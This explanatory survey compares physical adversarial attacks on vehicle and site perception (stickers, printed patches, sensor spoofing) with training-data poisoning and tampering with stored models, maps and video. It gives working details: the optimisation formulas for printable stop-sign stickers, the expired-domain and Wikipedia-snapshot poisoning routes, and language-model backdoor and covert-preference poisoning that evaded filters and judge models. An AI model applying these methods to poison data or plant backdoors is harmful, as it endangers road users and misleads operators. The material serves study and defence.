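# Physical-World Attacks on Machine Perception Compared with Data Poisoning and Data-Security Threats

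## How a perception system works and where it can be attacked

A perception system consists of sensors and the software that turns their readings into objects, distances and labels. Such systems assist drivers, check level crossings for stranded vehicles, watch fences at guarded sites and find cracks in bridges. Most now rely on neural networks, which can produce a wrong output after a small, deliberately chosen change to the input. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first effective method for computing such changes to 2013, though researchers had shown simpler tricks against spam filters by 2004.

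A physical attack exploits that weakness, or a weakness of the sensor, by deliberately changing the scene or the signal reaching a sensor so that the perception system makes an error. The attacker does this without opening a file or breaking into a computer. Data poisoning instead tampers with training data so that the trained model makes errors. A stored-data attack steals, alters or replaces data, maps, recordings or model files held in a computer system or passing through it. People confuse these attacks partly because any of them can contribute to a car driving past a stop sign.

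### One stop sign, from the road to the brake

Take a car approaching a stop sign in daylight. The sign's red face and white letters reflect sunlight differently. Some of the reflected light reaches the car's camera, where a lens focuses it onto a chip covered with light-sensitive cells. Each cell builds up an electric charge that depends on how much light it receives.

A converter then measures each charge and outputs a number, a step called digitisation. From this point on, the car has only a grid of numbers to represent the sign, one of perhaps thirty frames the camera produces every second. The frame sits in memory, travels over a cable to a computer, and may also end up in a recording that engineers later use for training.

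The computer feeds the frame to a neural network, a very long formula whose adjustable numbers (its weights) come from training on labelled examples. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes the network's output for a camera image as a set of detections. Each has a bounding box that locates the object in the image, a class label such as "stop sign", and a confidence score.

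Tracking software links detections across frames. It treats a sign visible for three seconds as one sign getting closer, and it gives little weight to a single stray detection. Planning software combines the tracked sign with the map and the car's position to work out where the car should stop. Control software turns that plan into a braking command.

Khan and colleagues point out that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct. The planner has no independent view of the road, so if the network labels the stop sign as a speed limit sign, the planner will compute a plan that would be sensible for a road with that speed limit.

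Unlike a camera, lidar and radar supply their own illumination. Lidar emits infrared laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional point cloud from the reflections. Automotive radar emits radio waves of changing frequency and compares the outgoing and returning waves to estimate distance and speed. Both must separate their own echoes from other incoming signals, so an attacker with a transmitter can try to imitate those echoes. Many vehicles also use sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of the scene, either before the software looks for objects or after it has detected them separately for each sensor. A fixed installation processes sensor data in much the same way, but the result may trigger an alarm or a maintenance order instead of a car's brakes.

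### Where each attack acts

The chain fits in one line of notation. Let *w* stand for the scene, *S* for the sensor and its converter, *D* for the training data, *T* for the training procedure and *f* for the network. Then

*x* = *S*(*w*),  *θ* = *T*(*D*),  *y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*)

where *x* is the frame, *θ* the weights and *y* the output. Poisoning changes *D*, and the weights *θ* come out wrong as a result. A stored-data attack can change *x* or *θ* directly, as numbers in a computer. A physical attack changes *w*, or the signal on its way into *S*, and leaves the rest of the machinery to run as its designers intended.

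| Point in the chain | What an attacker can change there | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training, before deployment | Images or labels that shape the weights | Data poisoning |
| Scene | The look, shape or presence of objects | Physical attack |
| Signal and sensor, before digitisation | Light, radio waves, sound or interference reaching the sensor | Physical attack, of the sensor-signal kind |
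| Frame in memory, on a link or in a recording | The numbers themselves | Stored-data attack |
| Model file or map | Weights or map entries | Stored-data attack |
| Tracking and decision | Often nothing directly: the error arrives from upstream | Any of the above |

*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on computer vision, also draws its main distinction between digital attacks, which change pixels after the camera has formed its image, and physical attacks, which act earlier, on the object or the imaging process. An intruder who edits a stored frame can choose every pixel, but someone who alters a sign cannot choose the camera's distance, angle or lighting. The alteration has to work despite those conditions, and it usually has to be large enough for the camera to register, so people may notice it too.

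Attackers can also poison training data after deployment, each time an operator retrains a model on data collected in service. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors that guard industrial control systems. An attacker who imitates faulty sensor signals during data collection can teach the next version of the detector to treat a real attack as normal.

Some hostile acts at the roadside are not physical attacks in this sense because they cause no perception error. If a thief removes a stop sign, for example, the car may crash even though its camera and network correctly detect that no sign is there.

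### Intact data and true data

Computer security describes data protection in terms of several properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data without authorisation. Authenticity means that the data come from their stated source, and availability means that authorised users can get them reliably and in time.

If somebody places stickers on a stop sign, the network may output "speed limit" even though all four properties hold. In this case the camera is genuine, its link to the computer is private, the frame matches, bit for bit, the one that left the converter, and it arrives on time.

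A computer can test whether a frame changed between capture and its arrival at the network by comparing the numbers in the two copies. It cannot test in that way whether the frame describes the road correctly, because its knowledge of the road comes through sensors, and the attacker has acted on what those sensors receive.

Attacks can also introduce errors at different stages of perception. When an attacker puts stickers on a sign, the camera records the sign accurately, but the system mislabels it. When an attacker fires laser pulses into a lidar, the measurement itself is false, because the point cloud contains points where there is only air. A check for physically implausible measurements could therefore detect the lidar attack but might miss the sticker attack.

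The word "integrity" has two meanings here. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as an attack that forces an AI system to misperform and to produce the outputs the attacker wants. The stickers violate integrity under that definition but not under the data-security one, since every bit is intact. A security officer who reads that an attack "violates integrity" may well turn to hashes and signatures, which protect only the data. The taxonomy also uses "privacy compromise" as its heading for what security specialists call a breach of confidentiality, and its glossary has no entry for authenticity.

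### What attackers do, know and want

Evasion means causing a trained model to make an error by manipulating its input at the time of use, without changing the model. The stickers are an example, and so is an intruder editing the pixels of a frame before it reaches the model. The term therefore specifies when the attack happens, but not whether the attacker stood beside the road or broke into the car's computer.

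Poisoning can degrade a model on all inputs, which ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal, or change its output for only a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned from poisoned data, that makes the model produce a chosen error when a trigger appears. A sign classifier with a backdoor might work normally for years and fail only on signs that carry a particular mark. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the input at the time of use.

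Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, or nothing. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights. White-box access is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to measure the worst case. White-box methods can still be useful to attackers without that access, because an attack computed on one model often works on another that does a similar job. A roadside attacker who cannot send test images to a passing car can prepare the attack on a substitute model beforehand.

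Attacks on perception can have different goals. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, while in an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. A hiding attack removes a real object from the list of detections, so the car does not brake. A phantom-object attack adds an object that does not exist, which may make the car brake hard on an empty road. For face recognition, Wei and colleagues make much the same distinction between dodging, where the system fails to recognise the wearer, and impersonation, where it mistakes the wearer for a particular other person. In "targeted poisoning", "targeted" refers instead to the few inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong.

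### What a success rate counts

Papers in this field usually report an attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attack has its intended effect. This rate means little unless the paper also defines a case, which may be a single frame, a trial from a fixed distance, or a whole encounter in which a car drives up to a sign and either stops or does not.

An attack's success rate per frame can differ greatly from its success rate per encounter, as an invented example shows. Suppose a camera records a stop sign for three seconds at 30 frames a second, or 90 frames in total, and the tracker accepts a sign after five correct detections in a row, then keeps it until the car has passed. An attack that spoils every fifth frame succeeds in 18 of the 90 frames, or 20%. But the tracker never gets five good frames in a row, so it never accepts the sign, and the attack's success rate per encounter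 is 100%. Another attack spoils all but the first five frames, for a per-frame rate of 94%. The tracker has already accepted the sign by then, so the car stops and the rate per encounter is zero. Both cases are extreme, since real trackers tolerate gaps and drop old detections, but they show that a percentage of spoiled frames does not convert into a percentage of missed stops.

An attack's success rate should be reported alongside how often the system fails without an attack. If a detector misses a distant sign in 25% of clean frames, an attack that "succeeds" in 30% of frames has raised the failure rate by only five percentage points.

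Comparisons between papers have the same problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026; not the NIST taxonomy with the same main title) surveys twenty years of work. Its comparison tables need footnotes where papers used different measures of success.

### How NIST and MITRE classify these attacks

The current edition of the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., AI 100-2, March 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Perception falls under "predictive AI", which covers models that classify or estimate. The taxonomy places data poisoning in the training stage, under the capability "training data control". It lists physical attacks as "physically realizable attacks" within evasion (NISTAML.022), which belongs to the deployment stage.

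The taxonomy associates evasion with "testing data control", meaning that the attacker can alter the samples a deployed model receives. The term describes an edit to a stored frame exactly, but it fits a sticker on a sign only loosely, because the attacker controls a physical object that a sensor later captures as data. None of the named attack classes for predictive AI is specific to sensor interference. Among attacks on stored data, the taxonomy includes tampering with a model's parameters, but it leaves attacks that resemble traditional cybersecurity attacks, including those on the platforms that run AI systems, to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

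The US non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains a catalogue, *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), or ATLAS, that more closely follows an attacker's working steps. It lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques for achieving them. The July 2026 release has an entry for "Physical Environment Access" (AML.T0041), which describes an adversary who influences a model through access to the place where its data are collected. This covers both cameras in service and cameras gathering images for future training, so the entry can apply to evasion and poisoning. Other entries cover stealing data from local systems, corrupting datasets and inserting a backdoor trigger.

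MITRE also grades each technique by maturity. It rates Physical Environment Access "Demonstrated" and the theft of data from local systems "Realized", the grade for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. Unlike the NIST classes, MITRE's related entry *Physical Countermeasures* separates things that mislead the model, such as printed patterns, disguises and decoys, from tools that disrupt the sensor, such as laser pointers.

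D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defensive techniques, links attacks to the digital objects they touch, such as files or network traffic. Its page for MITRE's *Physical Environment Access* lists no such object and includes an invitation to contribute one. The page may simply be incomplete, but a sticker on a road sign has no obvious digital object to list.

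## Data poisoning and tampering with stored data

In data poisoning and stored-data attacks, the attacker changes a model's training examples, weights, maps, or incoming video instead of altering the road. This requires a different kind of access from putting stickers on a sign and leaves different evidence.

### Poisoning as two nested problems

Developers train a model by searching for the weights with the lowest loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels in the training data. A poisoner knows this and supplies examples that make the lowest-loss weights bad ones. Let *D* now stand for the clean data alone, *P* for the poison and *ℓ* for the loss on one example. *G* measures what the attacker wants from the finished model, such as the share of stop signs it will mislabel. Then

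Developer: *θ*(*P*) = the *θ* that minimises Σ *ℓ*(*f*(*x*; *θ*), *y*) over all examples (*x*, *y*) in *D* ∪ *P*

Attacker: *P*\* = the *P* that maximises *G*(*θ*(*P*)), with at most *k* examples in *P*

The developer solves the upper line without knowing that *P* is there. The attacker's line contains the developer's, so the attacker would have to train a whole model on each candidate *P* to score it exactly. Because this takes a lot of computation, attackers use shortcuts, such as testing candidates on a smaller substitute model. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, uses a similar budgeted formula but also requires the poisoned set to stay statistically close to the clean one, because data checks will otherwise catch it.

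The choice of *G* determines the kind of attack. For general degradation, *G* is the average error on all inputs. For a targeted attack, *G* counts only the few chosen inputs, and the attacker typically doesn't need such broad access to the data. Gupta and Passerone also describe subpopulation attacks, which make the model less accurate on one group of inputs, such as temporary roadworks signs, while its overall accuracy stays high. For a backdoor, *G* counts errors on inputs that carry the trigger, and the attacker also has to keep accuracy on clean inputs high.

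Attackers also differ in how they alter the training examples. In label flipping, a crude method, the attacker labels a picture of a stop sign "speed limit", and anyone who opens the file can see that the label is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the label is correct and the attacker changes the image slightly. One such attack, feature collision, alters a correctly labelled image of a speed limit sign until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of a particular stop sign. Training on the altered image then puts that stop sign on the speed limit side of the boundary between the two classes. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of training-data poisoning, lists clean-label attacks both on models trained from scratch and on existing models that a developer fine-tunes. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) showed that backdoor attacks can also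 work without false labels.

The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, the rate is 1%. The same 500 images in a set of 400 million would make up 0.000125%, so a tiny rate can still mean many poisoned images.

### BadNets on traffic signs

Research on backdoors in neural networks usually starts from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a model. The customer keeps some test images private and accepts the model only if its accuracy on them reaches an agreed level. A dishonest trainer must therefore deliver a model that passes this test but still makes the chosen error when the trigger appears.

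Their main experiment used 8,612 pictures from a US traffic sign dataset and a detector with three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied training images, pasted a small trigger onto each sign, and relabelled the triggered stop signs as speed limits. They did this with three different triggers, and the resulting models classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. On clean images, the models' average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained only on clean images. A customer who looked only at the average would probably have accepted them.

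The results for individual classes look more suspicious. With one of the triggers, accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who tested each class separately might well have questioned this drop, although it could have had many causes.

These rates were measured on test images, not on drives past a sign. Gu and colleagues did photograph a real stop sign near their office with a trigger attached, and the model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. But this test used a single photograph, with no tracker or moving car. The attacker in this study is also very strong, because a hostile trainer can change the training procedure as well as the data.

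The backdoor partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US traffic-sign model and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as a developer might when adapting a downloaded model. The retrained model's accuracy on clean Swedish signs was 74.9%, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model retrained from one without a backdoor. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model. This 8.6-point gap is a much weaker effect than in the original model, but it arose without any mistake by the developer or any poisoned images in the Swedish data.

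Figures this specific are harder to find for recent driving systems. Gupta and Passerone discuss poisoned camera and lidar data in their 2026 survey, but their account of poisoning gives no success rates, and the traffic sign study they cite dates from 2020. They also say that studies of vehicle vision use such different datasets, models and metrics that the results are hard to compare. BadNets shows that a sign detector can learn a backdoor and still pass an ordinary accuracy test, but it doesn't establish how many images an attacker would have to add to a manufacturer's own footage today.

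### How an outsider gets into the training data

Most work on poisoning assumes that the attacker can change the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could do this, and found two ways to do it.

Split-view poisoning exploits the way developers share very large image datasets. The published dataset is often just a list of web addresses with captions, because the images would take up too much storage or raise copyright problems. Each user downloads the images from their original websites, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can register them and serve different images from the old addresses. Users may then train a model on images that the person who compiled the list never saw.

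Carlini and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they studied by spending less than $60 a year on expired domains. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, a set of some 400 million captioned images, and at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much smaller and older collection of faces. Older datasets are generally more vulnerable because more of their domains have expired, but 0.1% of the images in COYO-700M were already on expired domains the day it was released, and those domains cost less than $1,000 in total.

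They also checked whether anybody still downloads these lists. They bought six expired domains per dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers also tested the effect of poisoning much less than 0.01% of a dataset. They trained an image-and-text model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images in their own copy, or 0.00025% of the set, and left the captions unchanged. The poison changed the model's label for the targeted image in 60% of cases, a rough figure because it comes from only ten target classes. In another test, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as indecent, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. These results apply directly to machine vision, and the poisoned share was a tiny fraction of what $60 would buy.

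Frontrunning poisoning works on datasets built from periodic snapshots of pages anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do preserves it for anyone who trains on it. English Wikipedia takes its snapshots on a published schedule and copies the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can estimate when it will copy a given article.

Carlini and colleagues used Wikipedia's public records, without making any edits, to estimate how often a malicious edit would survive until the snapshot. For each article, they estimated the probability that editors would not yet have reverted the edit, counting it as zero if the edit would have come after the snapshot. With the best choice of timing, the average over all articles was 6.5%. For other languages, the same method gave a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

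The researchers' 6.5% figure assumes that Wikipedia has no other defences. In reality, limits on editing and bans on suspicious addresses would probably keep an attacker well below it. But the researchers also assumed only one attempt per article and used pessimistic estimates of the timing, so a persistent attacker might do better on a single article.

Official guidance later repeated these numbers without many of the caveats. *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, gives the same prices of $60 and $1,000. It also states that analysis "demonstrated" that malicious actors could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia". That figure was calculated from edit records, and the guidance omits the remarks about bans and editing limits. The guidance is still right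 to treat the attack as practical, since it can succeed with far less than 6.5%. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains in this way and found no malicious case.

How much this matters for perception depends on where a model comes from. A railway operator that trains a detector only on footage from its own cameras uses no data from expired websites. If it instead starts from a general image model that someone else trained on web data, its detector may inherit that model's faults, much as the Swedish sign detector did.

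### Whether the count or the share matters

Two results on language models have changed how researchers think about the amount of poison an attacker needs. They point in opposite directions.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The larger models received more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) against 6 billion for the smallest. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant. Since the largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, the poison rate at which the attack worked fell by roughly the same factor. The same pattern appeared when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the shorter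 training that adapts a finished model. For this kind of backdoor, the number of documents an attacker can insert therefore matters more than the percentage of the dataset they control.

In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues tried to make poisoned training data that nobody could filter out. They instructed one language model to feel warmly about a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer thousands of ordinary questions briefly. Then they deleted every answer that hinted at the subject, using about 100 word patterns and a second model as a judge. The remaining answers looked like plain, short replies, but other models fine-tuned on them still tended to pick up the preference. The researchers tested for it by asking 50 variants of "name your favourite …". Models trained on clean answers almost never named the subject.

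The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, although that count appears to include a control that only deletes a random tenth of the samples. A judge model given an exact description of the attack and its subject flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned samples. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on real examples of the poison, which an ordinary defender would not have. The classifier stopped the attack for one of four subjects, but for the other three, the model still named the subject in 34% to 56% of its answers.

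Rewriting every answer with another model helped more than the paper's summary suggests when it calls the reductions marginal. In one case, GPT-4.1 Mini with Reagan as the subject, rewriting cut the share of answers that named Reagan from 78% to 24%, though the model was still far from clean.

In their main experiments, Draganov and colleagues poisoned every training sample. When they mixed in clean samples, the attack's strength depended on the share of samples that were poisoned. An attack with 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues had found that strength depended on the number of poisoned samples instead. A plausible reason is that a rare trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so clean examples do little to weaken the response to it, whereas clean answers directly dilute a general preference. Neither study tested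 this explanation.

These results do not automatically carry over to vision. The attack in *Phantom Transfer* worked far better on open-ended questions, where the first model had some freedom in how to phrase its answer. A label for an object detector is only a class and a box, which leaves very little room to hide a preference. Image models that learn from captions or from another model's outputs are closer to the language case, and the LAION experiment shows that poisoning very few images can be enough to affect them. An experiment would be needed to find out whether the attack works on a detector trained on labelled road scenes.

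Poison can also be hard to notice in a model's performance. The NSA advises operators to suspect ordinary drift (gradual change in the input data) when accuracy declines slowly, and an attack when it changes abruptly. A backdoor may not affect accuracy until an input contains the trigger. The best evidence is then the training data, provided that the developer kept the exact set and recorded who supplied each part. If the poison is clean-label, though, the images may look normal to a person inspecting them.

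### Altered weights, maps and recordings

An attacker who can reach stored data does not need to influence training. The access required and the traces left by the attack depend on the target.

| Target | What the attacker needs | Effect on perception | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Write access to the model file, its download source or the update channel | Almost any error, in every unit that loads the file | The file differs from the approved copy |
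| Map or reference image | Write access to the map service or image archive | The system compares a true view with a false reference | Change records; conflict with what is on site |
| Live or recorded video | Access to the cable, network, recorder or receiving computer | The system analyses an old or invented scene | Repeated frames, timing errors, conflict with other sensors |
| Copy of the data or model | Read access, many queries, or closeness to the hardware | None directly; the copy can help a later attack | Access logs, unusual traffic or queries; sometimes nothing |

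Gupta and Passerone treat altered weights as part of what they call logic corruption. They consider it the most direct safety risk of the four kinds of model attack they compare, because the attacker can change the system's decisions, possibly on demand. Logic corruption usually requires privileged access to the model or to the process that produces it, but a single compromised model can end up in many vehicles.

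Gu and colleagues found the neurons that responded to the trigger in their backdoored US sign model and manually increased the weights leading into them. After retraining on Swedish signs, the model classified 45.1% of triggered images correctly, compared with 61.6% without the edit, so the attack was stronger. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, which made the attack easier to notice.

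Changing even one weight in a trained model makes its file differ from the original, so tampering is detectable in principle, but only if someone checks. Gu and colleagues examined a popular website where researchers shared trained models, each listed with a link and, in most cases, a hash (a short code computed from a file, used to check for changes). For one model, the listed hash did not match the file that visitors downloaded. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the owner had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. Another 22 listings had no hash.

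Comparing a model with its approved copy will not expose a backdoor if the approved copy already contains it. For example, if a dishonest trainer delivers a backdoored model as the original, every later copy will match it.

Maps and reference images are open to a similar attack, although the evidence is by analogy. Gupta and Passerone derive their list of threats from biometric systems, which compare a live face or fingerprint with a stored template. An attacker who can delete, modify or replace templates does not need to fool the camera. The same reasoning applies wherever software compares a new view with a stored one. If someone replaces the baseline photograph of a bridge with a later picture that already shows a crack, a program that looks for changes will not detect the crack.

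Vehicles might expose a false map by reporting that it doesn't match the road. Such reports are weak evidence of an attack, because maps also go out of date when roads change. Gupta and Passerone list the lack of up-to-date maps among the ordinary difficulties of automated driving. Records of who changed which map entry, and when, are likely to be more useful, unless the intruder could edit those too.

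In a man-in-the-middle attack on video, the attacker intercepts images between the camera and the software that analyses them. The attacker can watch the feed, alter frames or replay old ones. A guarded site is an obvious target for replay because one stretch of footage of a quiet fence at night looks much like another. A moving car is harder to deceive this way because the replayed footage would have to match the car's actual speed and steering.

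A crude loop of recorded video can be detected because it repeats frames exactly, whereas electrical noise in a live camera's sensor makes each frame slightly different. A more careful attacker could add fresh noise to each frame. The remaining clues would then be in the frame numbers, the timestamps, or footage from a second camera that recorded the intrusion.

Gupta and Passerone list "replay" under both evasion and man-in-the-middle attacks, which can cause confusion. Playing recorded frames into a camera's data link is a stored-data attack, but sending copied laser pulses into a lidar is a sensor-signal attack because the attacker doesn't touch the data link.

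Stealing a perception model does not cause it to make errors. The thief may be an employee with legitimate access or an outsider who got in through phishing or malware. Attackers who can query a model can also send it large numbers of inputs and train an imitation on its outputs, without opening the model file. Others reconstruct the model's structure by measuring the power consumption or timing of the chip that runs it. Copying a file may show up in an access log and mass querying may show up in the traffic, but measuring a chip may leave no record in the system.

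An attacker can use the stolen material to deceive the system later. Training images show which conditions the model was trained on and which were underrepresented. With the weights, a black-box attacker becomes a white-box one and can work out offline which change to a real sign or vehicle will make that model fail.

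## Altered objects, patches and signs

A pattern that makes a model fail when added to a digital image often stops working once someone prints it and puts it on a real object. The printer, the weather, the distance and the camera's electronics alter the pattern before it reaches the network.

### Why printed patterns fail

Distance is a major reason a camera loses the detail in an attacker's pattern. If a hypothetical camera spreads an object one metre wide over 1,000 pixels at a distance of one metre, a stop sign 76 cm across is 152 pixels wide at 5 metres but only 19 at 40 metres. At 40 metres, each pixel covers 40 mm of the sign instead of 5 mm, and the camera averages away any finer detail. Viewing the sign from the side also squeezes the pattern, and a moving car changes both distance and angle from frame to frame.

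A digital attack changes chosen pixels by fixed amounts, but a printed pattern can only reflect the light that falls on it, so shade weakens its contrasts and a low sun shifts its colours. The camera then adjusts exposure and colour balance, reduces noise and often compresses the picture. These steps tend to remove the faint, fine-grained changes that digital attacks rely on.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes two more obstacles. Printers cannot produce some colours and reproduce others inexactly. Digital methods also usually spread their changes over the whole image, including the trees and sky behind a sign, which an attacker cannot alter.

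### Expectation over transformation

The usual remedy is to design the pattern for many views at once. Let *δ* be the change to the image, *y*\* the wrong label the attacker wants, and *ℓ* the loss, which is now low when the network outputs *y*\*. A digital attack on a single frame *x* solves

*δ*\* = the *δ* that minimises *ℓ*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*\*)

usually with a limit on the size of *δ*. The answer suits that exact frame. Early adversarial images lost some of their effect when someone merely rotated or shifted them, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

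In the physical world the network receives *t*(*x* + *δ*) instead, where *t* stands for everything that happens on the way, such as scaling, rotation, blur and a change of brightness. The attacker doesn't know which *t* will occur but can describe the likely ones by a probability distribution *Q*. The sensible thing to minimise is then the average loss over that distribution:

*δ*\* = the *δ* that minimises E[ *ℓ*(*f*(*t*(*x* + *δ*); *θ*), *y*\*) ], with *t* drawn from *Q*

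Athalye and colleagues introduced this method, expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). For flat images, a transformation can be as simple as *t*(*x*) = *Ax* + *b*, where *A* rescales or rotates and *b* shifts values or adds noise. The researchers also treated rendering a three-dimensional model as a transformation, which let them produce solid objects that fooled classifiers from many viewpoints.

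Nobody can compute the average over all possible views exactly, so the attacker estimates it. At each step a program draws *K* random transformations and works out, for each one, how a small change to every pixel of the pattern would alter the loss. It averages the *K* answers and changes the pattern accordingly:

*δ* ← *δ* − *η* · (1/*K*) Σ ∇*ℓ*(*f*(*t*ₖ(*x* + *δ*); *θ*), *y*\*)

Here ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to *δ*, and *η* is the step size. A detail that helps the attack at 5 metres but hurts it at 40 tends to cancel out, while features that help in most views accumulate. Computing the gradient requires white-box access, so a black-box attacker runs the procedure on a substitute model.

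Eykholt and colleagues extended the formula for stickers on a sign:

minimise *λ*‖*M*·*δ*‖ + NPS(*δ*) + E[ *ℓ*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*M*·*δ*); *θ*), *y*\*) ]

*M* is a mask with ones where stickers may go and zeros elsewhere, which keeps the change off the background. The first term, with weight *λ*, limits the size of the change. The images *xᵢ* include real photographs of the sign from various distances and angles and in different light, because purely simulated views can miss physical effects. *Tᵢ* turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in each image.

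NPS, the non-printability score, handles the printer. For each colour *c* in the pattern, it multiplies the distances between *c* and every colour *p* that the printer can produce, then adds up the results:

NPS(*δ*) = Σ over *c* of Π over *p* of |*c* − *p*|

If *c* is printable, one of the distances is zero, so the product is zero. Otherwise the product is positive, and minimising it pushes the colour towards one the printer can reproduce.

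Attackers often add a smoothness term as well, called total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(*δ*) = Σ √( (*δ*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − *δ*ᵢ,ⱼ)² + (*δ*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − *δ*ᵢ,ⱼ)² )

An isolated speck raises this sum a lot, whereas a large patch of one colour raises it only along its edges. Penalising it therefore favours shapes that stay visible after printing and from a distance. The formula of Eykholt and colleagues omits this penalty. All such penalties limit which patterns the attacker can use, so the pattern may be weaker on any single frame than a purely digital one.

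### From printed photographs to road signs

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the first physical demonstration, in 2016. They printed digitally altered images, and a classifier still mislabelled some of them when they were viewed through a phone camera. In the same year, Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with patterns printed on eyeglass frames, although pose, distance and lighting hardly varied in their tests. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown and colleagues used a conspicuous printed patch that, when placed beside an object, could make a classifier report the attacker's chosen class in many different scenes. A pattern computed to make a model err when it is in view is now called an adversarial patch.

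Eykholt and colleagues applied the idea to road signs. They trained two classifiers, one on 17 kinds of US sign (91% accurate on test images) and one on German signs, with the stop signs replaced by US ones (95.7%). They then used both models' weights to compute posters that covered a whole stop sign and black-and-white stickers that covered parts of it. Both were meant to make the classifier output a particular speed limit.

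In the laboratory, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. For the road test, they mounted a phone on a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign, drove past at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had recognised the unaltered sign under the same conditions.

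| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success, still photographs | Success, sampled video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with subtle changes | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | No result given |
| Stickers in abstract blocks | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers in abstract blocks | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed in five of the 15 positions, four at 5 feet and one at 10 feet, and worked from every position beyond 10 feet. The attack was therefore weakest at close range, where a passing car would have its best view of the sign.

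The experiments also left out the difficult step of finding the sign, which a car has to do itself, because a person cropped each image so that the sign filled it. When Eykholt and colleagues instead cropped the images at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers made the US classifier output the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases and the German one in 60%. Lu and colleagues had tested altered signs on object detectors, which locate objects as well as label them, and concluded in 2017 that there was no need to worry. Eykholt and colleagues soon adapted their method to a detector.

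### Tests on commercial cars

Researchers can inspect academic models, but usually not the sign recognition in a production car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, using altered speed limit signs in real driving conditions. It left open whether such attacks would work on other cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested attacks on traffic sign recognition in four car models for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They don't reveal which four they used, but they name five candidates: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They concentrated on hiding attacks, which make a system miss a real sign.

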